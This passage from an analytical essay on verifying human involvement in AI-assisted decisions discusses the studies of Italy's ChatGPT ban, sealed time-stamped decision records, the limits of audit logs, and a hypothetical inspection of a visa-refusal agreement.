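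Less experienced users, whose accounts dated from 2017 or later, became more productive. They were about 10% more likely to be active in the first two business days, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest these users had been losing time to ChatGPT's mistakes, but concede that ChatGPT may simply have distracted them. The results come from a ban on a 2023 chatbot, so they are poor evidence of how banning the coding agents of 2026 would affect programmers.

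The two versions give an investigator reason to be careful. Someone who expected work to stop without AI and tested only for that would have missed both the smaller effect on issues and the rise among less experienced users. The first version's most striking number also came from one rare kind of event.

To check whether something else could have caused the differences, Kreitmeir and Raschky repeated the calculation for a false start date one week earlier and for the week before Easter 2022. They found mostly small and insignificant effects. GitHub Copilot, Claude and Bard remained available during the ban, and searches for virtual private networks, which let users evade it, jumped in Italy. The true effect of losing ChatGPT may therefore have been larger than the measured one.

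In *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues checked whether the ban reduced AI use. They ran an AI-text detector on financial analysts' reports and found less AI-written text from analysts in Italy during the ban. These analysts also issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same company. Comparing analysts who cover the same company rules out many other explanations, such as a week with little news about it.

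### Dependence is not decision

If an office stops work during an AI outage, it depends on AI, but that doesn't show that AI decides its cases, since the office would also stop during a power cut. The investors who traded less without ChatGPT may have used it to summarize long financial statements and then made their own decisions, or they may have bought whatever it recommended. Cheng and colleagues leave the mechanism to future research.

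The same caution applies to people. If refusals stop whenever the staff are away, the process needs something that the staff do, but this may be a careful assessment or just a click on "confirm". Interruptions are better for exposing false claims than for showing what each part of a process contributes. If a company says that an employee assesses every application, but it receives and refuses applications on a day when no employee had access to the system, the claim is false for those applications.

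### Records made at the moment of decision

Most timestamps come from systems built for other purposes, such as sending email. An organization can instead create records designed to show that a person made a decision. In 2013, Gubrud and Altmann proposed sealed, time-stamped records for autonomous weapons that would show that a human operator gave the order.

One way to build such a record is with a digital signature and a hash. The operator first receives the information needed for the decision, then enters the order and signs it with a secret key stored on a personal card. The system computes a hash of the record, a short code that would almost certainly change if anyone altered even one character. It immediately sends the hash to an outside body, which notes the time of arrival. The record, which may contain military secrets, stays with the operator's side. An inspector who later demands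 the record computes the hash again and checks that it matches the one the outside body received.

A match proves that the record existed by the time the outside body received the hash and that nobody has changed it since. To prevent someone from preparing orders weeks in advance, the system can require each record to include a random number that the outside body published a minute earlier. The record must then have been completed between the publication of that number and the arrival of the hash. Without an outside body, the timestamp is much weaker evidence. *Record Sufficiency* points out that it is a statement in the record like any other, so whoever writes a false record can also write a false time.

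The signature proves that someone used the key, but the owner may have lent the card to a colleague or left it in a machine that signs automatically. Requiring a fingerprint for each signature would make this harder, but it would not show whether the owner had looked at the order.

Sealing also cannot show that the set of records is complete. *Record Sufficiency* cites a proof by Zhao and colleagues that a log written only by the inspected organization cannot establish that nothing is missing from it. A military could seal every order a person gave and keep no record of attacks that software started. An inspector needs a list of events from another source, such as observed strikes, to look for those without a matching record.

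Zhao and colleagues also explain how to make a claim such as "a person approves every external email" testable. Both sides have to agree in advance on which emails count, which records they will use as evidence, who writes those records and what result would contradict the claim. The evidence can then support the claim, contradict it or leave it undecided. If they wait until a dispute begins, each side can choose the definition that favors it.

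### What a record has to contain

A record that contains only a name, a time and the word "approved" gives an inspector little to examine. *Record Sufficiency* proposes that a record must be true, and that a reader who has only the record and the documents it cites should be able to explain the decision, see what it does and does not establish, repeat the reasoning where possible, and challenge the result.

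Software can check only part of this. In one experiment in the paper, a reviewer decided how to label a dataset item after the people who examined it disagreed. The paper's author then altered the record to show a unanimous vote, and the false version passed all four automatic checks. Comparing it with the voting platform's log would have exposed the change, because the reviewer did not write that log.

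In a survey of 100 practitioners by Chappidi and colleagues, which *Record Sufficiency* also cites, some described coworkers who falsified records. In one account, someone changed records in bulk before an audit and changed them back afterwards. Hashes sent to an outside body at the time of each decision would have exposed these changes, but would not have stopped anyone from writing a false record in the first place.

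Required fields do not guarantee useful answers either. *Record Sufficiency* examines 25 moderation decisions in the EU's public database, each from a different platform. In 18 of them, no text explained why the particular content broke the rule. One platform had entered the French word for "empty" in the field for the facts behind the decision. Another admitted that it had copied the date of the decision into the field for the date of the content to upload the record. An analyst calculating the response time from that record would get zero, although the real delay was unknown.

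Legal logging duties, such as those in the EU's AI Act, address a related but different problem. A log of an AI system's operation can help an inspector find out when the system ran and what it produced, but it does not necessarily contain the reasons of the person who used the output. Article 86 of the Act covers those reasons more directly by letting people demand an explanation of some decisions that rely on high-risk AI systems, including the system's role and the main basis for the decision. But the organization writes that explanation, so an outsider still needs other records to check it.

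### An agreement that reserves decisions for people

Suppose two countries agree that software may read visa applications and recommend outcomes, but only officials may refuse an application. In one country, 40 officials in a single office refuse 600 applications a day.

An outside observer could ask applicants when they applied and when they received a refusal. Refusals that arrive on a day when the office is unexpectedly closed may be earlier decisions that the system released late. Applications both submitted and refused during the closure are much stronger evidence of a breach. The observer would still have to rule out that officials working from home or staff at another site made the decisions.

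An office closure is a more useful test than an AI outage because it can reveal refusals made without an official, which would breach the agreement. If refusals stop while the recommendation software is down, the officials depend on it, but the agreement allows that. If no refusals occur during closures, the country may be complying, or it may have set its software to wait until the office reopens.

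Refused applicants have their own copies of the decisions, so an inspector with access to the logs could pick refusals from these copies and ask the country for the signed record of each. If 5% of refusals had no record, a random sample of 60 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. The inspector could also compare signatures with leave records, and ask for an explanation if, for example, an official had signed 15 refusals while on vacation.

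The logs would also show how long each official had the file open, which the inspector could compare with the reading-time floor. At 600 refusals a day, each of the 40 officials has an average of 32 minutes per refusal in an eight-hour day, if they do nothing else. That is long enough to read many files, so the inspector would have to look at individual cases to find refusals where nobody had time to read the file.

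Timing data gathered from outside would be nearly useless if the agreement covered rare decisions, such as a company's choice to release a new AI model. Three such decisions a year are too few to show a daily rhythm, and an outage may never coincide with one. Signed records would then matter more, and an inspector could examine every one instead of a sample.

Neither the observer nor the inspector could tell whether officials had exercised judgment. As with the loan approvals, a file can stay open without anyone reading it, and officials who read everything may still agree with the software almost every time. Written reasons would not prove that they had exercised judgment, because an official who had not read the file could ask a language model to write some.

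The agreement could require officials to enter and sign a provisional decision before the software reveals its recommendation. The order of the records would then show that the official had not simply copied the recommendation, unless someone had leaked it. It would not show that the official had considered the case carefully, since an official in a hurry could enter "refuse" every time. Planted errors of the kind Pistillo and colleagues suggest would measure how often officials notice bad recommendations on average, but an official who catches nine out of ten may still have signed a particular refusal without reading it.
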